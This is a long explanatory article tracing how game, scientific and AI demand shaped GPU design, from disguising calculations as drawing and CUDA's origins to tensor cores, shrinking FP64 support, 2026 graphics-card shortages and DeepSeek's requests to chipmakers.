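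Sony and AMD have since planned more closely together. In late 2024 they announced Project Amethyst, a joint effort on machine learning for games, such as using neural networks to sharpen images that the chip has drawn at low resolution. In October 2025 Cerny and AMD's Jack Huynh presented three designs from the project. One joins processing units to work on a neural network together, another traces light rays, and the third compresses data moving to and from memory. All three existed only in simulation at the time, and Cerny hoped to use them in a console within a few years.

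In this co-development, Sony works with AMD before the design is fixed, which gives it a better chance of shaping AMD's general designs than requesting changes to a finished one would. If fast neural-network arithmetic and better use of memory bandwidth appear in AMD's chips, it will be hard to trace them to Sony, because AMD's data-centre customers want them too.

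## How graphics chips became general computing chips

AMD has data-centre customers for its graphics designs because scientists, and later AI researchers, found that game chips could do their calculations. Gamers had paid for fast chips, and neural networks happened to need the same arithmetic. But by the time many AI researchers were using GPUs, Nvidia had spent years making them easier to program and adding features for scientists. The usual story that AI got this hardware by accident therefore fits the early 2000s fairly well, but later years less well.

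### Calculations disguised as drawing

Scientists wanted to use the speed of graphics chips. The GeForce 6, a game chip from 2004, could do 108 billion floating-point operations a second, according to Dally and colleagues. A CPU, the main processor of a computer, could do about 8 billion at the time.

Two graphics features had made this speed usable for other work. Shaders let programmers choose the arithmetic for each pixel. Floating-point colour, which Carmack had wanted for realistic lighting, let a pixel hold numbers of almost any size.

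The chip still accepted only drawing commands. To add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer stored each list as a texture of 1,000 by 1,000 texels and had the chip draw a rectangle of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. For each pixel, the shader read one texel from each texture, added them and returned the sum as a colour. The finished picture held the million sums and could serve as a texture for the next step.

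Addition suits this method because every result has its own pixel. Counting how many of a million measurements fall into each of 100 ranges is harder. An ordinary program goes through the measurements once, adding 1 to the right counter for each. A pixel shader couldn't do that, because it could write only to its own pixel. The simplest disguised version uses one pixel per counter and has each pixel's shader read all the measurements, which takes 100 million reads instead of a million.

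Nvidia's white paper on Fermi, its 2010 chip design, lists other drawbacks of using earlier graphics chips for general computing. Programmers had to know graphics APIs and the chip itself well, and some scientific programs could not run because the chips lacked double-precision arithmetic (FP64).

A few AI researchers put up with these difficulties and fitted their software to existing graphics chips. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard ran a two-layer neural network on a GPU more than three times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. They wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software", whereas every PC now had a GPU. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard worked on convolutional networks,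 which apply the same small filters all over an image. They rearranged the filtering into matrix multiplications, which were easier to run fast.

### From Stanford to Nvidia

Meanwhile, a group at Stanford University was developing stream processing, a way of organising parallel programs. The programmer writes small functions, called kernels. The machine applies one kernel to every item in a long list and passes the results straight to the next kernel. If two kernels process a million numbers in turn, keeping the first kernel's results on the chip reduces the numbers moved to and from memory from 4 million to 2 million.

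The Stanford group first designed its own stream processors, Imagine and Merrimac. William Dally led the project. Ian Buck, a doctoral student whose thesis was *Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware*, wrote a 2003 paper on Merrimac with Dally and others. The group had created the Brook programming language for Merrimac, and Buck and other Stanford researchers adapted it to game chips. The Stanford University Graphics Lab listed demonstrating general-purpose programming on GPUs as the first goal of this work.

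Brook extended the C language, and its compiler translated programs into drawing commands, so programmers no longer had to write those commands themselves. Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) tested it on five applications in *Brook for GPUs*. The Brook versions ran about as fast as handwritten GPU code and up to seven times as fast as CPU versions. But the chip still ran the programs as drawing operations, so most of its limits remained.

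Removing them required changes to the chip. Dally began consulting for Nvidia in 2003 and worked with its engineers John Nickolls and Erik Lindholm to bring stream-processing ideas into the GeForce 8. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and led work on CUDA, a system for writing general programs for Nvidia's chips. This account comes from Dally and colleagues, so he is partly describing his own influence, but the dates of the Stanford papers fit it.

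Shimpi (2009) interviewed Jonah Alben, Nvidia's vice-president of GPU engineering, and gives a more modest account in *NVIDIA's Fermi*. Nvidia had worked out the G80, the chip in the GeForce 8800, in 2002 and 2003, and saw general computing as an opportunistic addition that the move to unified shaders made relatively easy. The two accounts are compatible, because Nvidia had good graphics reasons to build a chip with 128 identical processors, and the people from Stanford then helped make those processors useful for other work.

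The G80 could run a program without drawing anything, and the program could read and write anywhere in the card's memory. Nvidia announced CUDA with the chip in late 2006 and released it publicly in early 2007.

The chip also had 16 kilobytes of fast shared memory for each group of eight processors. Threads, which are copies of a program working on different data, could share numbers through this memory. They could also wait at a barrier until all the threads in their block had finished a step.

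Matrix multiplication shows why shared memory was useful. The G80 could do 346 billion FP32 operations a second, but it could read only 86 billion bytes a second from outside memory, or 21.5 billion FP32 numbers. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two operations, so a program that fetched both numbers from outside memory every time would manage 21.5 billion operations a second, about 6% of the chip's peak. If 256 threads instead load two blocks of 16 by 16 numbers into shared memory, 16 threads use each number, and the same memory traffic supports 344 billion operations a second. Real programs ran slower than this. Programs disguised as graphics had already avoided some fetches through the chip's texture caches, but shared memory let programmers control the reuse themselves.

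Direct3D 10 gave game programmers no way to share data like this, so Nvidia must have added the ability mainly for computing. It probably took few extra transistors. At the usual six transistors per bit, the 256 kilobytes of shared memory on the whole chip needed about 12.6 million, just under 2% of the G80's 681 million.

Nvidia had to train programmers as well as build the chip, because most scientific programs did one thing at a time and many were in Fortran. David Kirk, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois developed a graduate course in parallel programming, which they turned into a textbook. Nvidia also paid universities to teach CUDA. AMD saw the same opportunity and adopted Brook for its own unified-shader chips.

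### What scientists asked for

Once people were using CUDA, Nvidia could learn what they needed. The first big addition was FP64, in the GT200 design of June 2008. Shimpi writes that Nvidia added it only because of feedback from people who had used the G80 for computing. Nvidia says it gathered extensive feedback before setting Fermi's priorities, which included faster FP64, protection from memory errors, true caches and more shared memory.

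| | G80 (2006) | GT200 (2008) | Fermi (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 681 million | 1.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Processors | 128 | 240 | 512 |
| FP32 multiply-adds per clock cycle | 128 | 240 | 512 |
| FP64 multiply-adds per clock cycle | None | 30 | 256 |
| Shared memory per group of processors | 16 KB | 16 KB | 16 or 48 KB |
| Memory error correction | No | No | Yes |

FP32 is precise to about seven decimal digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 in FP32 gives 16,777,216 again, so a simulation that adds many small changes to a large total can lose them all. FP64 doesn't have this problem until the total is about half a billion times larger. Colours on a screen need far less precision than FP32 provides.

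Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the chip detect and repair accidental bit flips. In a game, a flipped bit might spoil one pixel for a sixtieth of a second. In medical imaging or financial options pricing, two uses that Nvidia mentions, it could produce a wrong result that nobody notices. Turning ECC on reduced the memory available to programs by 12.5%, so a card with 3 gigabytes had 2.625 left.

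Dally and colleagues put Fermi's FP64 speed at 750 GFLOPS, but the data sheet for the card that scientists could buy, Nvidia's *Tesla C2050 / C2070 GPU Computing Processor* (2010), gives 515. The card had 448 processors running at 1.15 GHz, and each pair could finish one FP64 multiply-add per cycle. Even a chip with all 512 processors would have needed a clock speed of about 1.46 GHz to reach 750 GFLOPS. Nvidia had promised 520 to 630 GFLOPS in an announcement that ThomasNet News reprinted as *Parallel Processers Deliver High Performance at Low Power*. The finished card narrowly missed that range but was about seven times as fast in FP64 as the previous generation.

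This is better evidence of steering than most of the game cases. Scientists needed the features before Nvidia built them, Nvidia named their requests as the reason, and their programs benefited. The features also took up space on the chip. Measured by bit pairs, one FP64 multiplier is about 2.4 times as large as two FP32 multipliers together, although Nvidia could save some of that space by using the same circuits for both formats.

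It is less clear that gamers lost anything. They might have had a faster or cheaper chip without these features, but Nvidia also published a white paper that called the same chip the world's fastest GPU and dedicated it to PC gamers.

Error correction is better evidence than FP64 that scientists influenced Nvidia in particular. Fermi was the first GPU to have error correction, and it is hard to think of a reason to add it for games. FP64 is weaker evidence because AMD had something similar. A reader pointed out in a comment below Shimpi's article that AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a game card, already did over 500 GFLOPS in FP64.

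### Who paid

Scientific customers can't have been paying for all this in 2009. Shimpi thought Nvidia seemed to be "building GPUs for a world that doesn't exist". He reports that Tesla, Nvidia's line of computing cards, had brought in less than 1.3% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. That share somewhat understates scientific demand, because researchers also bought ordinary game cards.

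Agarwal and Levy's rule gives a rough estimate of how far Nvidia was building ahead of customer demand. In Nvidia's early tests, Fermi ran FP64 programs up to 4.2 times as fast as the GT200. Fermi had 2.1 times as many processors, so the emphasis on FP64 accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Doubling the speed for customers who bring in 1.3% of revenue is an average gain of 1.3%, weighted by revenue, which would justify using about 1.3% of the chip. The larger multipliers, with the wiring and storage they need, probably took more than that.

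Nvidia was therefore betting on customers it didn't have yet. It estimated that GPUs could win $1.13 billion of business over the next 18 months from oil exploration, supercomputing, universities, defence and finance, but it didn't list AI as a market. Its favourite example was the oil company Hess, which had replaced 2,000 servers costing about $8 million with 32 Tesla units costing about $400,000. Shimpi noted that the $400,000 didn't include the servers needed to run the Tesla units.

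Game sales helped in two ways, the first of which was volume. Nvidia's Tesla C1060 was essentially a GeForce GTX 280 with more memory, so scientists got a chip whose design and production gamers had largely paid for. Glaskowsky, in a white paper also called *NVIDIA's Fermi*, argued that annual demand for millions of high-end GPUs made fast, affordable computing products possible. A company selling only to scientists would have had to recover the cost of a three-billion-transistor chip from a tiny market.

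Game profits probably also paid for features that gamers didn't use. Computing cards brought in so little that the money had to come from the rest of Nvidia's business, which was mostly graphics. There seems to be no public figure for what Nvidia spent on CUDA, the university courses or the extra circuits, so outsiders can't tell how large this subsidy was. It might have been modest for the G80, where the additions were small, and considerably larger for Fermi.

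Nvidia's push into scientific computing had begun to succeed before AI became a large market. In November 2012, Titan, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, became the fastest in the world.

### Neural networks on game cards

AI researchers got much larger speed-ups after CUDA than before it. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. A GTX 280 game card ran the standard version 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains for the largest networks. Training a four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks.

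They had to arrange the work carefully to get this speedup. Moving data between the PC's memory and the card was slow, so they kept all the parameters on the card and sent training examples over in large batches. They also used the card's shared memory where they could. The card was only about 10 times as fast as the CPU on a network in which each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, because the matrices were smaller.

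The next year, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of card to test whether old methods had merely lacked computing power (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). They trained plain networks of up to 12 million weights with backpropagation, an algorithm from the 1980s that works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. Their best network misread 0.35% of 10,000 handwritten digits. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%.

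The graphics card made the main training calculations 40 times as fast. Training the best network took 114.5 hours, so without the card it would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

AlexNet demonstrated the same thing to a much larger audience. This convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its margin was so large that most computer-vision researchers switched to neural networks. Training it took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 game cards, not the two weeks Dally and colleagues report.

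AlexNet ran on the GTX 580, a Fermi card, so it used a design that Nvidia had adapted for scientists. It did not benefit from FP64 or error correction, the features scientists are best known for requesting. CUDA certainly helped, and the new caches and larger shared memory may have helped too. AlexNet therefore benefited from work done for scientists as well as for gamers.

Google was training neural networks on CPUs at the time. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters on unlabeled images from 10 million YouTube videos. One unit learned to respond to human faces and could tell them from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Another responded to cats, which made the experiment famous. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores.

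Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), using three machines with four GTX 680 game cards each. (Dally and colleagues give the number of GPUs as 48, but it should be 12.) Their network was somewhat larger, with 1.8 billion parameters, and took a couple of days to train. Its best face detector was 88.2% accurate. They also trained a network of 11 billion parameters on 16 machines with 64 GPUs, but its best units were slightly worse at recognising faces and cats than the smaller network's, so the extra computing power didn't help by itself.

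Coates and colleagues' first GPU code reached only 300 GFLOPS on cards capable of more than 1,000. Each unit in Google's network took input from its own patch of the image, so the chip had to do scattered calculations instead of multiplying large matrices. They changed the network so that blocks of units took input from the same patch. The chip could then multiply dense matrices, and the most important step reached 885 GFLOPS. Researchers were already choosing network designs that suited GPUs.

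Bryan Catanzaro, who co-wrote the paper, worked for Nvidia. According to Dally and colleagues, the project's software eventually became cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks. Nvidia was now helping AI researchers directly, though with software for existing chips.

### How much was luck

AI researchers were lucky that games needed so much multiplication and that so many people played them. Game developers had no reason to think about neural networks when they asked for floating-point colour or more flexible shaders. Without the game market, later AI hardware would have been at serious risk of the same fate as the earlier AI hardware that Steinkraus, Buck and Simard described.

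Researchers could program the chips easily by 2009 because Dally, Buck and their colleagues at Stanford had set out to make parallel computing practical, and Nvidia had hired them to help do it. From 2009 on, all the researchers described here who trained neural networks on GPUs used Nvidia cards and CUDA, although AMD sold the same gamers chips that could do comparable arithmetic. If Nvidia had done nothing, AI researchers might have been able to use AMD's cards, but they would probably have had to do much more of the work themselves.

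Nvidia's planners aimed mainly at science, but at least one of them, Buck, knew about neural networks early. A patent application by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) on running machine learning on GPUs goes back to a December 2003 filing, before Buck joined Nvidia. There is no sign that this earlier work affected the G80, whose new features were useful for almost any parallel program.

The AI researchers asked chipmakers for little. AlexNet's creators expected to get better results just by waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets. Tensor cores, which Nvidia designed for neural networks, arrived only in 2017.

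## How AI demand has changed the GPU

AI researchers started using GPUs without asking Nvidia for much, but in 2016 Nvidia began changing its data-centre chips to suit them. The newest generation, Rubin, is on sale. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's November filing, lists five cloud companies receiving Rubin systems.

### What Nvidia added

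Nvidia's 2016 Pascal design did 21.3 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS) in 16-bit format (FP16) and 10.6 trillion in 32-bit format (FP32). Earlier Nvidia chips could only emulate FP16 in software. The shorter format also lets a chip hold twice as many weights and fetch them in half the time.

Researchers were already training neural networks at low precision by 2015. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers on the subject from that year, by Courbariaux and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues. Nvidia had probably begun work on Pascal before either paper came out, since a chip takes two to three years to design.

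The tensor core followed in 2017, with the Volta design. An ordinary GPU instruction performs a single multiply-add, which counts as two operations. A tensor core instruction multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third to the product. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction performs 128 operations.

This saves energy because the chip must fetch and decode each instruction and collect its numbers before doing any arithmetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that this overhead takes 30 units of energy and each operation takes 1. An ordinary instruction then uses 32 units for 2 operations, or 16 per operation. A tensor core instruction uses 158 units for 128 operations, or about 1.2 per operation. A larger instruction has more numbers to collect, but Dally and colleagues say that the tensor core makes the overhead negligible. Nvidia's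 chips already saved energy by sharing each instruction among 32 threads.

Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes 68.7 billion multiply-adds, or 1.07 billion of the 4×4 steps. The tensor core multiplies in FP16 but can add in FP32, because long sums lose accuracy in FP16. Adding 1 to 2,048 in FP16 gives 2,048, so a layer with thousands of inputs could lose many small contributions.

Later generations shortened the numbers further, to FP8 in Hopper (2022) and FP4 in Blackwell (2024). *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) explains why FP8 has two versions. One has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, because computing a network's answer takes more precision. The other has 5 and 2, because computing the changes to the network's weights takes more range. FP4 has only 16 possible bit patterns, so small blocks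 of numbers share a scale factor that fits those few values to the range the block needs.

The shorter formats help even when arithmetic isn't the bottleneck. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in FP16 and about 35 in FP4. The chip has to read all the weights to write each word for a single user. Blackwell's B200 reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs at least 17.5 milliseconds per word in FP16 and about 4.4 in FP4.

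Ampere, the 2020 design, added structured sparsity, which skips some of the multiplications by zero. The developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, usually the two closest to zero. For example, the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The chip stores only the two remaining weights and their positions, and does half the multiplications. The network then needs some further training, after which Dally and colleagues say it loses no accuracy on a wide range of tasks.

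Large networks also need many chips, which have to exchange results. In training, each chip processes different examples, and the chips then combine the changes they compute for the weights. For 10 billion weights, these changes take up 20 gigabytes in FP16. Nvidia's NVLink connection ran at 300 gigabytes a second on the V100, the main Volta chip, so sending them took at least 67 milliseconds. Ampere's A100 doubled that speed. NVLink connected A100s in groups of 8, and it connects 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack.

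Pascal had introduced NVLink along with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. HBM raised the highest memory bandwidth among Nvidia's data-centre chips from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. Scientists needed both features too, so AI demand only partly explains them. Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer used NVLink to connect its GPUs to IBM processors, and many simulations spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

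### The 317-fold gain

Dally and colleagues report that Nvidia's GPUs became 317 times faster at inference (running a trained network) between 2012 and 2020. They compare peak arithmetic speeds, not the time a particular network takes to run. Kepler, the 2012 design, could do about 4 trillion operations a second on 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). The A100, from 2020, can do 1,248 trillion a second on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) with sparsity.

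Their figures for the A100, together with one from Dongarra and colleagues, allow a rough breakdown.

| Step | Trillion operations a second | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler, FP32 | about 4 | |
| A100, ordinary units, FP32 | 19.5 | 5× |
| FP16 instead of FP32 | 78 | 4× |
| Tensor cores | 312 | 4× |
| INT8 instead of FP16 | 624 | 2× |
| Structured sparsity | 1,248 | 2× |

The gain falls by half, to a factor of about 158, if the network doesn't use sparsity, and to about 79 if it also needs FP16.

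The share of the speedup attributed to tensor cores depends on the order of the steps. In this table, tensor cores contribute a factor of 4 and shorter numbers a factor of 8. But the A100's tensor cores can also take FP32 numbers and shorten their fractions to 10 bits, a format called TF32, which runs 8 times as fast as ordinary FP32. If that whole gain is attributed to tensor cores, they contribute a factor of 8 and shorter numbers a factor of 4. The table's order is probably fairer, because some of TF32's speed comes from its shorter fractions.

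The effect of manufacturing is the hardest to separate from that of AI demand. Together with changes in chip size, clock speed and power, manufacturing explains much of the fivefold gain in ordinary units. It also supplied the transistors for the tensor cores, so even the features that look most like responses to AI depended partly on technology push. Still, Nvidia could have used those transistors for more ordinary units, and Dally and colleagues are right that most of the overall gain came from changes made for neural networks.

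In 2024, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed a larger gain of a thousandfold in eight years. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Huang compared 19 TFLOPS of FP16 on a Pascal chip with 20,000 TFLOPS of FP4, with sparsity, on the B200. In FP16 without sparsity, the B200 reaches 2,250 TFLOPS, about 118 times the Pascal figure. Its ordinary units reach only 80 TFLOPS, about four times the Pascal figure, and its tensor cores provide the remaining factor of 28.

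The ordinary units had been faster in the previous generation, at 134 TFLOPS. A program that couldn't use tensor cores, or hadn't been rewritten for them, could therefore run more slowly on the newer chip.

### Doubling times

To get a steadier estimate than a comparison of two chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure over time, so the slope gives a constant yearly growth rate. For arithmetic, they used each chip's peak speed, switching to the tensor-core figure once tensor cores supported a given number format. The speeds below exclude gains from sparsity.

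| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.67 |
| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 units | 40.1% | 2.05 |
| FP64 speed, chips with few FP64 units | 20.1% | 3.79 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 |
| Price at launch | 14.8% | 5.03 |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 |

At these rates, FP16 speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth less than eightfold. A program already limited by memory bandwidth would therefore speed up on a new chip by much less than the increase in FP16 speed.

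Two of the growth rates are overstated. From 2020, the study counts TF32 as FP32, so some of the apparent FP32 progress comes from less precise arithmetic. The study also sorts chips by how many FP64 units they have. When Nvidia nearly eliminated those units from its top chip in 2025, the chip moved to the other group, so the 2.05-year doubling time for FP64 speed leaves out the sharpest fall.

The research group Epoch AI had found that FP16 speed grew by only 36% a year. It studied 170 devices from several makers and counted tensor cores separately from ordinary units. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip, and that most AI developers use Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Their method is better for describing what those developers could buy, but riskier for prediction, because it treats the one-time introduction of tensor cores as part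 of a steady trend. They themselves doubt that the trend will last, because number formats can't keep getting shorter.

### What happened to FP64

For several GPU generations, Nvidia could satisfy both AI developers and scientists. Dongarra and colleagues list the speeds, shown here in TFLOPS, and the memory bandwidth, shown in trillions of bytes a second.

| | V100 (Volta) | A100 (Ampere) | H200 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) |
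|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 7.8 | 9.75 | 33.5 | 40 |
| FP64, tensor cores | None | 19.5 | 67 | 40 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

Nvidia added FP64 tensor cores for scientists in Ampere. It reversed course with Blackwell, cutting peak FP64 speed by 40% from the previous generation while more than doubling FP16 speed.

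The next chip, the B300 of 2025, cut FP64 speed much further. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's MI355X, released the same year, was 63 times as fast in FP64. AMD rates the MI355X at about 79 TFLOPS in that format, so the B300 reaches only about 1.25 TFLOPS. The B300 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, although halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer that Nvidia reused the FP64 transistors for AI formats, but Nvidia has published too little about the chip to confirm this.

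Dally and colleagues, two of whom worked at Nvidia, did not foresee this. In 2021 they expected FP64 speed to keep growing by roughly 35% a year, with some slowing. Without any slowing, the A100's 19.5 TFLOPS would have become about 87 by 2025.

The effect on scientists depends on their programs. Dally and colleagues say that a typical scientific program needs 1 to 4 bytes from memory for every FP64 operation. At 1 byte per operation, memory can support 4.8 TFLOPS on an H200 and 8 on a B200. Both figures are far below the chips' peak FP64 speeds, so such a program runs faster on the B200 even though its peak is lower. The lower peak mainly slows programs that multiply large matrices, such as Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers.

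The B300 has about the same memory bandwidth as the B200, but its FP64 units are too slow to use all of it. A program that needs 1 byte of memory traffic per FP64 operation would run at less than a sixth of its B200 speed. One that needs 4 bytes would run at 1.25 TFLOPS, compared with 2 on the B200.

Scientists can avoid some FP64 arithmetic by solving a problem roughly and then correcting the answer. To solve 7x = 10, a program might start with a rough answer of 1.4. Since 7 × 1.4 is 9.8, the error is 0.2, and solving 7x = 0.2 roughly gives a correction of 0.029, which brings the answer to 1.429. Another round makes it 1.42857. The program needs precise arithmetic only to calculate the errors. Dongarra and colleagues used this method on a system of 32,000 equations, using FP16 for the rough solutions. The method was 5.2 times as fast as FP64 alone on a V100 and 2.9 times as fast on an H200.

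Another option is emulation, which gives FP64 results without FP64 units. It works like long multiplication with groups of digits. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a program can split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. It multiplies each piece of one by each piece of the other, puts the right number of zeros after each product, and adds the four results. Dongarra and colleagues cut each FP64 number into seven 8-bit pieces, which could mean 49 small products for a single multiplication. This is still worthwhile because the B200's tensor cores handle 8-bit numbers roughly a hundred times as fast as FP64.

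In the paper's test, the B200 ran Linpack at 34.5 TFLOPS with its own FP64 units and at 68.4 TFLOPS with emulation, which also did 70% more work per watt. The result is encouraging for the programs that the B200 hurt, but this kind of emulation helps only with matrix multiplication, which many simulations do little of. Four of the five people who wrote the paper worked for Nvidia, which has an interest in showing that scientists can manage with fewer FP64 units. The paper describes its measurements as preliminary.

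Dongarra, the fifth, works at the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge. According to the paper, most simulations in fields such as fluid dynamics still depend on FP64. Some scientists doubted that they needed so much FP64 even before Nvidia cut back. Domke and colleagues asked in the title of a 2019 paper whether FP64 units had become an "embarrassment of riches".

AMD offers a comparison that was missing for most of the game features. It also sells to AI developers, but its chips run some of the US government's largest scientific supercomputers too, and it kept far more FP64. The B300's design was therefore a choice, and customers seem the most likely reason for it. AI developers could have brought about the cut without asking for less FP64, by valuing other uses of the chip space more and providing most of the revenue. The B300 may prove to be a low point for FP64, since Nvidia's announced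 figure for Rubin is about 33 TFLOPS without emulation, close to that of Hopper's ordinary units.

### Separate chips for games

Nvidia also removed graphics circuits from its largest data-centre chips. The A100 has no display outputs and no ray-tracing units, which speed up realistic lighting in games. In the H100, the first Hopper chip, only 2 of the 66 processor clusters can run vertex and pixel shaders, the programs that draw 3D graphics.

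These removals barely affect gamers, because Nvidia makes other chips for them. Those game chips also have less of some hardware than the data-centre chips. In the Ampere generation, the chip in the larger game cards has 2 FP64 units in each group of processors, while the data-centre chip has 32. Some data-centre cards, however, use the game chips and keep their ray-tracing units.

Gamers have also gained from AI hardware. Since 2018 Nvidia's game cards have had tensor cores, which Nvidia first built for AI. Games use them for DLSS, Nvidia's system for sharpening images with a neural network. AI hardware became useful for graphics, the reverse of what had happened in the 2000s.

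The separation has come to matter more to gamers as their share of Nvidia's revenue has shrunk. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and Nvidia's financial years end in January.

| Financial year | Games | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 |

The 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026), and the others from Nvidia's annual reports. In the last full year before Volta's release, games brought in about five times as much revenue as data centres. The tensor core, like Fermi, was therefore a bet on future customers, though this time Nvidia already had a growing market. Google's TPU, already in use by then, may have been another reason to hurry.

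By the 2026 financial year, games brought in only 7.4% of Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia sold one chip to everyone, a feature that took up 3% of the chip and made games 12% faster would bring a revenue-weighted average gain of 0.9%. Nvidia would have no reason to include it, though it would easily be worth the space on a chip sold mainly to gamers.

Nvidia stopped reporting games revenue separately in April 2026, when it merged games with its other businesses outside the data centre, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment*. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The merged segment, which also includes workstations, robots and cars, brought in the other $8.2 billion, 42% more than a year before.

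AMD's business has moved the same way. Its games division brought in $779 million in the second quarter of 2026, less than 7% of the company's revenue and 31% less than a year earlier, according to an article on the Chinese games site 3DM (黑白, 2026, *游戏玩家无人在意！AMD游戏收入暴跌31% NV早不再单列*). AMD mainly blamed weaker orders for console chips late in the consoles' life, but also said that expensive components had raised graphics card prices and reduced demand.

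### Memory and supply in 2026

Gamers still compete with AI data centres for parts, even though their GPUs have separate designs. Data-centre GPUs mostly use HBM and game cards use GDDR, a cheaper kind of graphics memory, but AI demand has made both scarce. TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) describes memory as the main problem for makers of cheaper cards. In August, *The rest of this year is going to suck even harder* (James, 2026) reported that PC Partner, one of the largest card makers, also expected a shortage of the GPUs themselves.

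Card makers have responded by bringing back old products. In June, *Old Nvidia RTX 3060 GPUs are being quietly resurrected* (Allan, 2026) reported that the RTX 3060 and 3050, designs about five years old, were returning to sale.

Supply may have tightened further since. A Chinese distributors' forum reported that Nvidia would send card makers 20 to 30% fewer game GPUs from November 2026 to January 2027. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the cut may apply only to China. Faisal also found a US listing for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best game card, at over $6,200, more than three times its official price.

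Some of the shortage may have another cause. TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* reports one analyst's theory that Nvidia is deliberately "channel stuffing", which normally means sending distributors more goods than they can sell in order to record the revenue early. The growth in Nvidia's merged segment doesn't show whether the theory is right, because it could come from higher prices or from products other than game cards.

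Even if AI demand caused the whole memory shortage, the shortage would be weaker evidence of steering than the loss of FP64, because a company can run short of memory without changing its chip designs. But the shortage has apparently changed Nvidia's roadmap for games. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, reported in July that Nvidia had finished a new set of game cards but was holding them back. They need 3-gigabyte memory chips, which cost two to three times as much as the 2-gigabyte chips on the cards already on sale.

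## How AI developers now specify chips

AI developers can change a chip company's designs just by outspending its other customers, which is probably how they brought about the cut in FP64. They also tell chip designers what they need, much as game developers have. Some publish requests, as Carmack did. Others help write standards, which can influence many companies' chips, as Direct3D did. The largest developers now order or design their own chips, which gives them the kind of control console makers have.

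### What DeepSeek asked for

One of the most detailed public lists of requests comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, May 2025) explains how the company trained its V3 language model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and what it would like chip companies to change. The H800 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules.

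DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of a word) to only eight of them, plus one more that handles every token. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to one another.

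DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic in FP8, but Hopper's tensor cores lost precision when adding up the products. A core adds 32 products at a time. It lines them up with the largest one, keeps 13 binary places and drops the smaller digits. Suppose the largest product is 1 and each of the other 31 is 1/16,384. The sum should be about 1.0019, but the core returns 1 because the smallest amount it can keep is 1/8,192. Zhao and colleagues asked for sums in FP32, or for a precision that programmers could set themselves.

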